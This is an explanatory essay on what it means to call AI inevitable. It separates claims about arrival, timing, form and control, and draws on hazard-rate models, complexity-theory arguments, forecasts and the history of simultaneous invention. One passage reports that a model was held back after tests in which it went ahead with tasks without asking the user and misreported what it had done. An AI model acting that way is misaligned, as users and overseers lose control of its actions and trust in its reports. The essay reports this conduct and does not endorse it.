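# In what sense is AI inevitable? Arrival, timing, form and control

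## What does it mean to call AI inevitable?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that people use intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation, writing a program or proving a theorem. Some of the people who build it, sell it or fear it say that its further development is inevitable. Others answer that people are choosing to develop it and could choose otherwise. The disagreement matters because a government that thinks nothing can stop a technology will spend its effort adapting to it and may never ask whether to prevent it.

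Part of the quarrel is about words. Someone who says "AI is inevitable" may be making any of four claims:

- the arrival claim, that advanced AI will exist at some time, with no date attached;
- the timing claim, that it will exist by a certain date, or that nobody can move the date much;
- the form claim, that it will have a certain technical design, degree of autonomy or set of values;
- the control claim, that certain firms or states, or nobody at all, will build and govern it.

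Claims about AI's arrival, timing, form and control each need their own evidence. Physics and neuroscience bear on arrival, because they help show whether machines can do what brains do. Evidence about timing comes from rates of progress and spending, and evidence about form comes from how engineers settle on designs. Control depends on money, chips and law, and on whether anyone can make a very capable machine follow instructions. A person may accept one claim and reject the rest. Many people are sure that advanced AI will exist some day but have no opinion about whether it will resemble today's chatbots.

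The term "AI" is also ambiguous. "Advanced AI" means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The more common term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. No agreed test for AGI exists, so two people can agree on every fact about AI systems and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Superintelligence, which some writers shorten to ASI, means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Many speakers mean something much more modest. In *Is “AI” Inevitable?*, the nuclear physicist Ron Belmont (2026) takes colleagues who call AI inevitable to mean that people will widely adopt chatbots and keep them for a long time. That could happen even if nobody ever builds AGI.

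### Inevitability as robustness

An outcome is inevitable to the degree that it would still occur if people chose differently. Rain that falls anywhere in a valley ends up in the same river, but on a ridge, landing a metre to one side can change which sea a drop reaches. Philosophers of science think of inevitability in the same way when they ask whether science was bound to reach its present results. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science*, a chapter in Leiden University's repository, asks whether all or most of history's possible paths converge on the actual outcome. This question is separate from whether the world is deterministic, because paths can converge even in a world with real chance. Yemima Ben-Menahem's chapter *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009) likewise treats necessity and contingency as degrees of stability, and defines an event as contingent to the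 extent that it is sensitive to its initial conditions.

An outcome can be almost certain without being inevitable, because people could still prevent it. Drivers in Britain will almost certainly keep to the left next year, but Parliament could change the rule. An inevitable outcome can also be unexpected. If an undiscovered asteroid had been heading for Earth in 1700, nobody could have prevented the impact, and nobody would have thought it likely.

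A small calculation with invented numbers keeps the two ideas apart. The chance of an event $E$ is the sum, over every choice $c$ that people might make, of the chance that they make it times the chance that $E$ then follows:

$$P(E)=\sum_c p(c)\,P(E\mid c)$$

Suppose people will continue some line of research with probability 0.99 and stop with probability 0.01. If they continue, $E$ happens with probability 0.99, and if they stop, it never happens. Then $P(E)$ is about 0.98, and a forecaster should call $E$ nearly certain. But if we define robustness as the lowest chance of $E$ under any available choice, the robustness of $E$ is zero, because people could stop. Unlike the forecast, robustness doesn't depend on $p(c)$, the probability that people make choice $c$.

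People easily confuse an outcome that is very likely with one that is unavoidable. Belmont charitably reads "inevitable" as very likely on present information. He then supposes that AI will be everywhere unless a major social movement prevents it, and calls for such a movement. In calling for it, he assumes that the outcome can be prevented and is therefore at most near certain.

Inevitability is also weaker than logical necessity. A triangle must have three sides because a figure with four would not be a triangle. A history in which engineers stopped improving computers in 1990 would have been odd but not contradictory, so nothing in the future of AI is logically necessary.

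Physical necessity seems too strict a standard for inevitability, because free choices can add up to an outcome that is hard to shift. *On Inevitability* (2026), by the blogger Fernando Borretti, uses that standard. It reserves the word for such things as planetary orbits, sunrises and conservation laws, and denies that any human action is inevitable. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, took a different view in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, while he was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He argued that history is more than the sum of everyone's efforts, because the system sometimes counteracts them. One of his examples is that the German and Japanese economies returned to their pre-war paths within a decade of the devastation of the Second World War. That recovery was not physically necessary, but it was much more robust than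 most things people do.

### What a complete claim has to state

An outcome can only be robust against something, so "AGI is inevitable" is an incomplete claim. To complete it, a speaker has to state the event and how specifically they are describing it, the date, the range of choices under which the event would still happen, and the conditions they take for granted.

The claim that AI is inevitable is either false or impossible to check unless the speaker says which disturbances the outcome would survive. In *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, writes that proof would require rerunning history and getting the same result whatever the disturbance. No technology meets that standard if it is taken literally, because a large enough asteroid in 1700 would have prevented the steam engine and everything after it.

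A speaker can also make a claim of inevitability easier to defend by moving an obstacle from its range to its conditions, but this makes the claim less significant. An extreme case is "AGI will come, provided that nobody prevents it."

Joseph Martin, in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* (2013), arrived at a similar list for scientific results. He distinguishes claims that science is contingent by how it is contingent, which elements of it are contingent, and what those elements depend on. He concludes that the possible positions are diverse and do not lie along a single spectrum. The same seems true of AI, which is one reason we would learn little by asking people to rate its inevitability from one to ten.

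Here are four complete versions of "AGI is inevitable". The dates are for illustration.

| Version | Event | Date | Range of choices | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare arrival | Someone builds AGI | None | Any firm or state may drop out | Research and industry continue somewhere for centuries; no lasting worldwide ban |
| Dated arrival | Someone builds AGI | By the end of 2036 | Any single firm may drop out | Investment and the supply of chips keep growing; no ban; no global catastrophe |
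| Ban-proof arrival | Someone builds AGI | By the end of 2036 | Any single firm may drop out, and the United States and China may jointly ban the work and enforce the ban | No global catastrophe |
| Named winner | An American firm builds AGI by enlarging today's language models (systems that learn to predict text) and keeps it under its control | By the end of 2036 | Any single firm may drop out | Investment and the supply of chips keep growing; no ban; no global catastrophe |

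Bare arrival is the weakest version and the most plausible, partly because its conditions already exclude the most obvious way it could fail. Dated arrival is a forecast about which serious people disagree. Ban-proof arrival is much stronger, since it implies dated arrival but doesn't follow from it. Borretti's description of the industry counts heavily against ban-proof arrival. He counts only two companies at the frontier, both in one city and spending hundreds of billions of dollars on small advances, and only two countries in the race. A ban by both countries, if it held, would cover nearly all of the work. Two companies looks too low, since Google DeepMind also trains frontier models, but the argument would still hold if there were five or six.

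The named-winner version fails for a different reason. It makes too many claims at once. Suppose that, given AGI by 2036, the probability that the builder is American is 0.8. Suppose the probability that the design is an enlarged language model is also 0.8 if the builder is American, and the probability that the firm keeps control is 0.8 if both are true. The named-winner version is then about half as probable as AGI by 2036 alone (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), although each part seemed likely.

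### How finely to describe the event

The invention of some kind of telephone was less dependent on chance than the invention of Bell's telephone in 1876. If Alexander Graham Bell had died in 1875, his telephone would not have existed, but someone would still have invented one, since Elisha Gray applied for a patent on the same day as Bell. Kelly makes the same point about light. He writes that the electric incandescent bulb was inevitable, but a coil of tungsten in an oval vacuum bulb was not.

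Kelly illustrates inevitability with numbers borrowed from Danny Hillis, an inventor who co-founded the prototype shop Applied Minds. Perhaps 10,000 people conceive of a possibility, such as electric lighting. Of these, 1,000 imagine how it might work, 100 think through the details, ten get a device to run for long, and one gets it widely adopted. Kelly concludes that the chance of someone getting a light bulb widely adopted was 100 per cent and the chance that it would be Thomas Edison was one in 10,000. Neither figure is a measurement. Hillis was offering a metaphor, the 100 per cent has the benefit of hindsight, and one in 10,000 treats Edison as a random member of the crowd, though Kelly says in the same chapter that some inventors are better than others. The direction of the argument still holds. As an idea acquires a material, a circuit, a manufacturer and a price, fewer people share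 it and more of it depends on who they happen to be.

A description can also be too coarse. In *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, an essay on his blog The Technium, Kelly separates two senses in which a technology might be inevitable. In the first, which he calls trivial, the technology only has to exist once. Nearly every possible technology is inevitable in this sense, because some tinkerer will eventually build it. In the second, people adopt the technology so widely, and with such momentum, that their individual choices no longer control it.

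Kelly's test case is the picture phone. An artist sketched one in 1878, the German post office demonstrated working prototypes in 1938, and AT&T put commercial versions into New York phone booths after the World's Fair of 1964. AT&T gave up about ten years later, after peaking at about 500 subscribers. Some 45 years after the fair, Kelly was making free video calls to his daughter in Shanghai but thought the habit had still not become common. He could argue the case either way, and suggested that the device was perhaps "more inevitable over a 50-year span". Since 2020, video calls have become routine for people who work from home. Whether the picture phone seems inevitable therefore depends on which event is meant (a prototype, a product or a habit) and on when the question is asked.

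AI can be described broadly, as a machine that beats people at some intellectual task, or more specifically, as one that does most intellectual work. A still more specific description is one company's system, with that company's rules about what it will refuse to do. Pocket calculators met the first description long ago. The more specific the description, the less robust the outcome. Much of what people hope for or fear from AI, such as whose interests it serves and how far it acts on its own, belongs to the more specific descriptions.

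### The scale of the question

Historians of technology have debated a similar problem for decades. Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology develops by its own logic, shapes society, or both. Its critics, the social constructivists, study how particular people with rival ideas and interests settled on a design, and they point out that the bicycle, for example, did not have to take the shape it did.

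When Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell, colleagues in his department told him that no serious person held the determinist view. He came to think that the two camps were mostly asking different questions with different tools. Scholars who work up close, through ethnography or detailed narrative, tend to conclude that individuals and their ideas decide what happens, while those who study centuries and whole economies tend to reach determinist conclusions. Dafoe thinks both can be right, each at its own scale. He compares the dispute to a science of waves in which one group studies the wind, another studies thrown rocks, and someone else notices that the water is always highest when the Moon is overhead but cannot say why. The first two groups would be wrong to dismiss that observation because it lacks a mechanism.

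Dafoe also separates several views that go under the one label, and they differ in strength:

- Technological politics is the easiest to accept: people build their aims into things, as when the planners of Paris laid out straight boulevards that helped cavalry reach a riot.
- Technological momentum refers to sunk costs. A city that has spread out around the car finds it hard to become a city of pedestrians.
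- Unintended consequences, a theme of the political theorist Langdon Winner, leave history buffeted by the side effects of one invention after another, with neither a plan nor a fixed destination.
- The strongest view concerns long-run trends such as the growth in the energy that civilisations use, and here Dafoe supplies the missing mechanism himself: military and economic competition. Groups may ignore a new technology until one of them gains an advantage from it, after which the others must adopt it or lose resources to the group that did.

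His example is Japan, whose rulers gave up firearms for roughly two centuries, by his account so thoroughly that gunmakers lost the skill. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon, and within about fifteen years Japan was remaking itself on Western lines. The Japanese had a real choice within their own country for two centuries, but it lasted only as long as stronger powers left them alone.

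The finding may depend on the method, since scholars who average over centuries smooth out individual decisions, and those who read minutes and letters find little else. Dafoe also allows that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, which weakens his mechanism in the case of AI, though he thinks it still operates through talk of national security. The argument from scale works best where many actors compete and no single one matters much. If a handful of firms decide how AI develops, a few of their decisions may settle the large-scale outcome. Dafoe seems to see this, as he says he left academic work for DeepMind partly because, at pivotal moments, a lot depends on the ideas and character of the people in the room.

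Kelly attributes a technology's development to three causes. Some of it is inevitable, because physics and the way complex systems organise themselves would produce it in any rerun of history. Some is contingent, because earlier inventions and accidents constrain what can come next. People choose the rest, individually or collectively. On this view, electrification had to come in some form, but it was open whether it would use direct or alternating current, be patented, or have for-profit or non-profit owners, and the outcomes affected what people built on it. Kelly considered telephones inevitable, but not the iPhone. He thought that cars would inevitably become more robotic, but that whether people clone themselves was a choice.

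Applied to AI, the division suggests that arrival is mostly inevitable, while form and control are mostly contingent or chosen. This is only a suggestion, because Kelly's method of sorting cases is weak. He lists twelve qualities that he thinks technology increases in the long run, among them complexity, diversity, efficiency and sentience, and proposes that a technology is more inevitable the more it advances them. Such a long, loose list will fit almost anything that has survived, and because it includes sentience, intelligent machines qualify nearly by definition. Kelly says he cannot usefully predict which of eleven controversial inventions is inevitable within fifty years, and he grants that nobody can prove inevitability from a single run of history.

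### Borretti's n-inevitability

Borretti's essay, published on 31 August 2026, objects to calling AI inevitable without giving a date. He argues that "inevitable" then covers the whole future of humanity, in which almost anything will happen, including human extinction, if only because of thermodynamics. This lets people argue from the likely state of the world in a million years that we should build superintelligence now. Borretti compares this to asking why, if you are going to die some day, you should not die today. He proposes writing "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years, and denies that AGI is 5-inevitable or that superintelligence is 10-inevitable.

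Specifying the number of years makes arguments easier to check. If the event is that someone has built AGI within n years, its probability cannot fall as n grows, so whatever is 5-inevitable is also 10-inevitable. But AGI could fail to be 5-inevitable and still be 50-inevitable. Borretti's argument about the industry concerns the next decade, so his closing statement that human action is not inevitable goes well beyond it.

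But a date does not specify the range of choices. Borretti's evidence is that a few expensive firms with little political power do the work, so governments could stop them. Someone who thinks AGI is very likely within five years because governments will do nothing can accept all of this. If they specified the range, the two might even agree that AGI is 5-inevitable against the withdrawal of any one firm but not against an agreement between the United States and China. The concentration of work in a few firms is mainly evidence that joint action could stop AGI, because if only one firm stopped, a rival would still be at work.

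Form and control are also missing, and n fits them less neatly. Once someone has built AGI, it will always be true that someone has, but a design that dominates in 2036 may be obsolete by 2050, and a leading firm may lose its lead. Claims about form or control therefore have to describe the state of things at a particular date, and their probability may fall as that date gets later.

### Two meanings of control

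"Who will control AI?" can mean which people will govern it or whether any people will. Borretti's essay addresses both. He writes that two companies and two countries are in the race, which describes who holds the technology. He also writes "We will lose control", meaning that superintelligent machines would have an existence of their own and would destroy humanity incidentally, as a stray shell destroys an ant colony.

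Dominance over rivals and the ability to direct an AI system can each exist without the other. An essay published in January by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) describes a world in which some companies and governments keep control of their own AIs but cannot protect their people from other AIs that nobody controls. A single firm could also beat all its rivals and then find that its system no longer does what the firm intends. So a prediction that the United States, or a certain company, will control AI claims both that it will get ahead of its rivals and that it will be able to direct its systems. Export rules, capital and the supply of skilled engineers are evidence about who will get the systems first. Whether the owners can then direct them is a technical question that a lead over competitors does not answer.

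## Will advanced AI be built eventually?

The usual argument that someone will eventually build advanced AI has three premises. First, machines can in principle do what skilled people do, because the human brain is a physical object and already does it. Second, people have strong reasons to build such machines. Third, no obstacle will stop them permanently. If all three are true, someone will eventually build advanced AI, but the argument doesn't establish when or with what design.

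Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, summed up the argument in 2019: "Technology happens because it is possible." The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes him in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) and replies that technology happens because people make it happen, and that they can choose not to. Lovely is right that technology doesn't get built just because it is possible. But people may not choose to stop, and only a lasting stop would disprove the claim that advanced AI will be built eventually.

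### The Technological Completion Conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the argument as a conditional, which he called the Technological Completion Conjecture. If scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He defines a possible technology as one consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

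Bostrom compares the set of possible capabilities to a large but finite box, and research effort to sand poured into it. Where people pour the sand determines where it piles up first, but if they keep pouring, the box fills. He expects researchers to reach neglected capabilities either by an indirect route or because general advances make the direct route so easy that it takes very little effort.

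He gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve, however long people work on it. Or it might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues. Even if the conjecture is true, research might stop before it is complete. For AI, the arrival claim could therefore fail in three ways: intelligence is too hard to engineer, people permanently choose not to build it, or civilisation collapses or stagnates before anyone succeeds.

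People sometimes read more into Bostrom's conjecture than he claims. It concerns basic capabilities, so it doesn't favour any design. It gives no dates, and he allows that funding one line of research over another can bring some capabilities sooner. He also says that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. He allows that if history were rerun, there might be no Industrial Revolution, only a slow trickle of invention. Nor does the conjecture imply that any single AI system will be generally intelligent, because a large collection of specialised tools might be able to do most intellectual work.

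The evidence for the conjecture is the long accumulation of useful knowledge. This record is impressive but one-sided, because we know much more about the capabilities people have obtained than about the possible ones nobody will ever reach.

### What "eventually" means

A hazard rate, written $h(t)$, is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. In a short interval $dt$, the chance that advanced AI fails to arrive is $1-h(t)\,dt$. Multiplying these chances over all the intervals up to time $t$ gives the chance that it still has not arrived. Subtracting that from one gives the chance that it has:

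$$P(T\le t)=1-\exp\left(-\int_0^t h(s)\,ds\right)$$

Here $T$ is the time of arrival, and the integral is the cumulative hazard. The probability approaches one only if the cumulative hazard grows without bound. The claim that advanced AI will be built eventually is therefore a claim about the hazard in the distant future, for which we have no data.

The rates in this table are invented to show how much depends on that behaviour.

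| Hazard rate | Median wait | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 100 years | Chance ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 10% a year | 7 years | 63% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Constant 2% a year | 35 years | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| 10% a year at first, falling by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 10 years | 12 years | 47% | 63% | 63% |
| 10% a year at first, falling as 1/(10 + *t*) | 10 years | 50% | 91% | 100% |

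Arrival is certain under either constant rate, but the median wait, $\ln 2/h$, differs by 28 years. A person who is sixty today would probably live to see advanced AI under one rate but not the other.

The third row shows what lasting restraint would require. The cumulative hazard is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the chance that advanced AI is ever built is $1-e^{-1}$, or 63 per cent, and the chance that it never arrives is 37 per cent. To get even that, people would have to halve the yearly chance about every seven years and never let it recover. Fifty years from now it would have to be below 0.07 per cent, even though computers and the knowledge of how to use them would presumably have improved.

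In the last row, the hazard also falls towards zero, reaching 5 per cent after ten years and 1 per cent after ninety, but it falls so slowly that arrival is still certain. Bostrom uses the same logic to argue that a civilisation cannot cycle for ever between growth and collapse. If each cycle carries some chance of breaking out, the pattern ends with probability one unless that chance converges to zero "at a sufficiently rapid rate".

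The model can also include his condition that research continues. Suppose advanced AI has a constant hazard $h$, and events that would end research for good have a constant hazard $g$. AI then comes first with probability $h/(h+g)$. If $h$ is 2 per cent a year and $g$ is 0.2 per cent, the probability is 91 per cent. If strict international control cut $h$ to 0.1 per cent, the probability would fall to 33 per cent. Imperfect restraint could therefore make arrival unlikely, but only because something that ends research would probably happen first.

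Finally, the hazard may be zero because the task is impossible or hopelessly hard. If the probability of that is $q$, the chance of arrival cannot exceed $1-q$, however long people try.

The model also helps with an old complaint, that predictions of the singularity (an abrupt transformation of human life, usually by superintelligent machines) keep slipping. Bostrom notes that the mathematician I. J. Good, writing in 1965, expected it before 2000, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, writing in 1993, before 2023, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, writing in 2005, by 2045. The gaps are 35, 30 and 40 years. A constant hazard of 2 per cent would produce much the same pattern, because the median is always 35 years away until the event happens. The slipping dates are therefore weak evidence against eventual arrival. They are strong evidence against a high constant hazard, since at 10 per cent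 a year from 1965, the chance of having got this far without the event would be about 0.2 per cent. (The real hazard was surely not constant, given what computers could do in 1965.)

### Is it too hard?

The human brain shows that about 1.5 kilograms of matter can write novels and prove theorems, but not that a digital computer can, or that engineers can find the right arrangement, which took evolution billions of years. Even so, anyone who thinks advanced AI is impossible has to name a property of brains that engineers could never copy, even by working with living cells.

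A more serious objection grants that machines could think in principle and denies that anyone can build one in practice. The cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved this mathematically. They assume that human thinking is a form of computation, and then imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, with no errors in the data, and she may use any method of machine learning, present or future. Her task is to find a program, no longer than a fixed limit, that does slightly better than chance. Suppose a situation takes $n$ bits to describe. Let $p_n$ be the chance that the program responds as a person might, and $c_n$ the chance that a behaviour picked at random would do as well.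 For some fixed number $d$, and for all large enough $n$, she needs

$$p_n-c_n\ \ge\ n^{-d}$$

Her examples come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Her margin over chance may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some power of $1/n$. She only has to succeed with non-negligible probability.

The proof links Ingenia's task to a problem known as Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem supplies a source of labelled examples and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable if a large family of hard problems has no fast solution, which most computer scientists assume but nobody has proved. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it several times on the labelled examples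 and test each resulting program on fresh ones. If any program beat chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist, and she would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude that she has no such method, and that the resources she needs grow astronomically as situations approach real-world complexity.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys" of human thought, and that AGI is not inevitable in the foreseeable future. If this is right, advanced AI is one of the capabilities Bostrom describes as possible but out of reach, at least for anyone who tries to learn it from examples of behaviour. The proof doesn't cover an engineer who copies the structure of a brain, because she would have information that Ingenia, the paper's hypothetical engineer, lacks.

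Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. In the informal argument, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the formal proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones unlike anything a person does. The theorem therefore shows that no method can quickly learn every such distribution, which specialists have long accepted. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard ones. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would apply to ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs that computers have learned to classify, and even to the trivial task of telling dark images from bright ones.

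He also rejects the claim that the idealised conditions make the result a lower bound on the real difficulty. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier in some ways, such as by assuming perfect data, but may have made it harder by letting the distribution be arbitrary.

One way to repair the proof would be to argue that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary, since a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts this because human working memory is small, and learning may become much easier if the data include the written intermediate steps. A repaired proof would also have to define "human-like" precisely and deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. Image-recognition networks succeed partly because their bias suits natural images, and nobody has ruled out a bias that suits human behaviour.

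Guerzhoy's objection seems to me decisive against the proof as published. As he says, it leaves open whether the conclusion is true, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But they set too high a standard when they say that anyone who claims AGI is inevitable must show that they have a tractable procedure for finding it, since evolution produced people without any such proof.

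The systems of 2025 and 2026 are relevant to this dispute, but they can't settle a theorem about how difficulty grows with complexity. Van Rooij and colleagues say that present systems fail to meet even the low standard in their formula. Taken literally, that is hard to accept, because a random string of characters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, and a chatbot usually gives one. They also say that performance cannot scale up. Since then OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a very difficult set of mathematics problems, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software designed for OpenAI's models and 62.7 per cent with the neutral software that the test's organisers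 use to compare models, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

Doing well on tests with clear rules and answers is still some way from doing most intellectual work. In a June post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), a theorist calls an AI disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős impressive, but says that for every AI proof there are hundreds of problems on which AI has made no progress. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco, fell behind on the rent, granted leave too freely and lost $62,000 in four months. The strong test results therefore lower the probability $q$ that the task is hopelessly hard, but not to zero.

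### Could people refrain for good?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that restraint cannot last. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not keep from reaching the valley floor. They have an interest in this conclusion, since they work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate whole jobs, and the essay ends by inviting engineers to apply. But their argument is worth considering because it offers a rule for when restraint works.

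People can give up a technology if it has good substitutes or pays off slowly. Nuclear power had coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity as substitutes, so countries could restrict it at little economic cost. Human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. Nuclear weapons were far more powerful than any alternative, and many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. Barnett and colleagues think advanced AI is like nuclear weapons, because it would raise productivity in almost every field and any country that refused it would fall behind. They concede that delay and regulation may be possible.

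Their evidence is weaker than it looks because most of it concerns attempts to control the spread of existing technologies, not to prevent their invention. They cite Catholic monarchies that failed to control printing, Britain's failed ban on exporting industrial machinery, and the failure of the United States to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. Engineers had also built nuclear reactors before governments restricted them. Cloning, the only case on their list in which people have held back from a feasible technology altogether, counts against their argument.

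If the chance of someone cloning a person had been 10 per cent a year, there would have been only a 5 per cent chance of going thirty years without it. At 2 per cent a year, the chance would have been 55 per cent. Thirty years without a cloned person is therefore good evidence that restraint can keep the yearly chance low, but poor evidence that restraint can last for centuries.

Nuclear weapons support the arrival claim. International agreements have helped to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small, but the weapons exist, and that claim requires only one builder. A treaty that stopped most countries from building advanced AI would not prevent its arrival if one country still built it.

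Lovely is more hopeful about history, writing in his newsletter, Obsolete, that people can shape the forces behind technology and have done so before. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in the essay Keep the Future Human, calls the inevitability of AGI and superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate". He proposes hard global limits that would keep AI's general capability at about the human level, and thinks they would leave room for a large industry making useful tools. If he is right about the tools, advanced AI has a substitute, and by Barnett and colleagues' rule people could do without it. They reply that a tool always needs a person to use it, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

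A second reply is that an owner gains little from a powerful system that won't do what the owner wants. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) reports that in tests the model sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user and did not always report accurately what it had done. If such problems got worse as systems became more capable, firms and governments would have their own reasons to stop. But the problem may be solvable, in which case the incentive to build would return, and one firm's delay is little evidence that the hazard would halve every seven years.

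### How sure are those who expect it?

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Fisher and Severini distinguish "strong" from "weak" believers in AI's transformation of society. This claim goes beyond arrival, since someone could expect AGI but doubt that it would change much. Strong believers think the transformation is certain. Vinge wrote in 1983 that we could be surer of the singularity than of the technical process that would bring it about. A decade later he attributed the singularity to accelerating progress, machines that improve their own intelligence, and the human desire for competitive advantage. Kurzweil grants that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that its successors produce steady exponential growth overall. He traces this growth back to the beginning of the universe and calls the singularity our "destiny".

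The weak believers think the outcome is likely. Fisher and Severini give Bostrom as an example. He thinks it depends on technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and he considers both conditions probable but not guaranteed.

Bostrom's position is easier to defend, because we can't infer from a trend that a cumulative hazard grows without bound. One of his objections to Kurzweil is that Kurzweil picks fast-moving fields such as computing, while the world economy takes about 20 years to double. Fisher and Severini recall a failed extrapolation from the 1900s, when the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal extraction to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

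They also argue that the camps disagree more about history than about the technology. The disputed points include whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what course technological change takes in the long run. Expertise in building AI systems gives people only limited authority on these questions.

The best available summary of expert opinion also gives a high probability that falls short of certainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median probability of 80 per cent that, before 2100, more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave 2050 as the year in which this would happen, if it happened.

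The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so the two answers together imply only about a 40 per cent chance of arrival by 2050. A constant hazard of about 2.2 per cent a year would reproduce both answers, though the panelists may not have thought in those terms. The 20 per cent not assigned to arrival before 2100 includes the possibilities that AGI comes later, that it never comes, and that it exists but most of the panel denies it.

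### Has it already arrived?

Some people in the industry think AGI has already arrived. At the launch of Astra on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). When reporters asked whether he was making a formal declaration, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said on the day of the launch that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

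Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* describes two reviews that reached different verdicts from much the same test results. Analysts at Forrester, a research firm, classed Astra as an early form of competent AGI because it learns, collaborates and builds tools, though they conceded that it learns only within a session and collaborates unreliably. The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence did not yet justify the label.

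Huxiu traces the disagreement over AGI to four incompatible definitions. OpenAI defines AGI by economic value, the researcher François Chollet by the efficiency of learning, Google DeepMind by a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic by the acceleration of research. Infobae distinguishes "functional" AGI, which does well-defined tasks under human supervision, from "robust" AGI, which can work alone. People who say that AI has reached the human level usually mean functional AGI, and people who deny it usually mean robust AGI or superintelligence.

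*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes this point more formally. It argues that claims that AGI exists or is inevitable have no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, the method of evaluation and the resource budget. The paper also includes a proof that no computable procedure can correctly certify every system as AGI or not. People can still test a particular system on particular work.

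The US government has added to the confusion over terms. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Infobae reports that, until Congress has a new definition to consider, the order keeps the one in existing law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Under that definition, "superintelligence" includes spam filters, which have existed for decades.

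Under the definition of advanced AI used here, the answer depends on what counts as "most" intellectual work and how reliably a system has to do it. Astra's mathematics would meet almost anyone's standard. But the unpaid rent in San Francisco suggests that AI systems still can't do some ordinary work that a competent shop manager can.

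## What does the history of simultaneous invention show?

Nobody can rerun history to see whether the same machines would appear again. The nearest substitute is to study multiples, which are inventions or discoveries that two or more people make independently at about the same time. If several people reached a result without each other's help, it probably didn't depend on any one of them. Writers who think advanced AI is bound to come often rely on this evidence.

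### The record

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. They include the calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and sunspots, which four men observed in 1611. Ogburn thought that an invention depends mainly on the tools and knowledge a society already has. Need alone does not produce an invention, since people had always wanted to stop babies dying but for most of history could not.

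The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, proposing that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that those made only once are "the residual cases, requiring special explanation". *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that some of his evidence came from the chemist Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that other people made again without knowing of his work. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a good number of investigators have turned to the problem. He added that this idea was itself a multiple, since Macaulay, Engels and Einstein had all come upon it.

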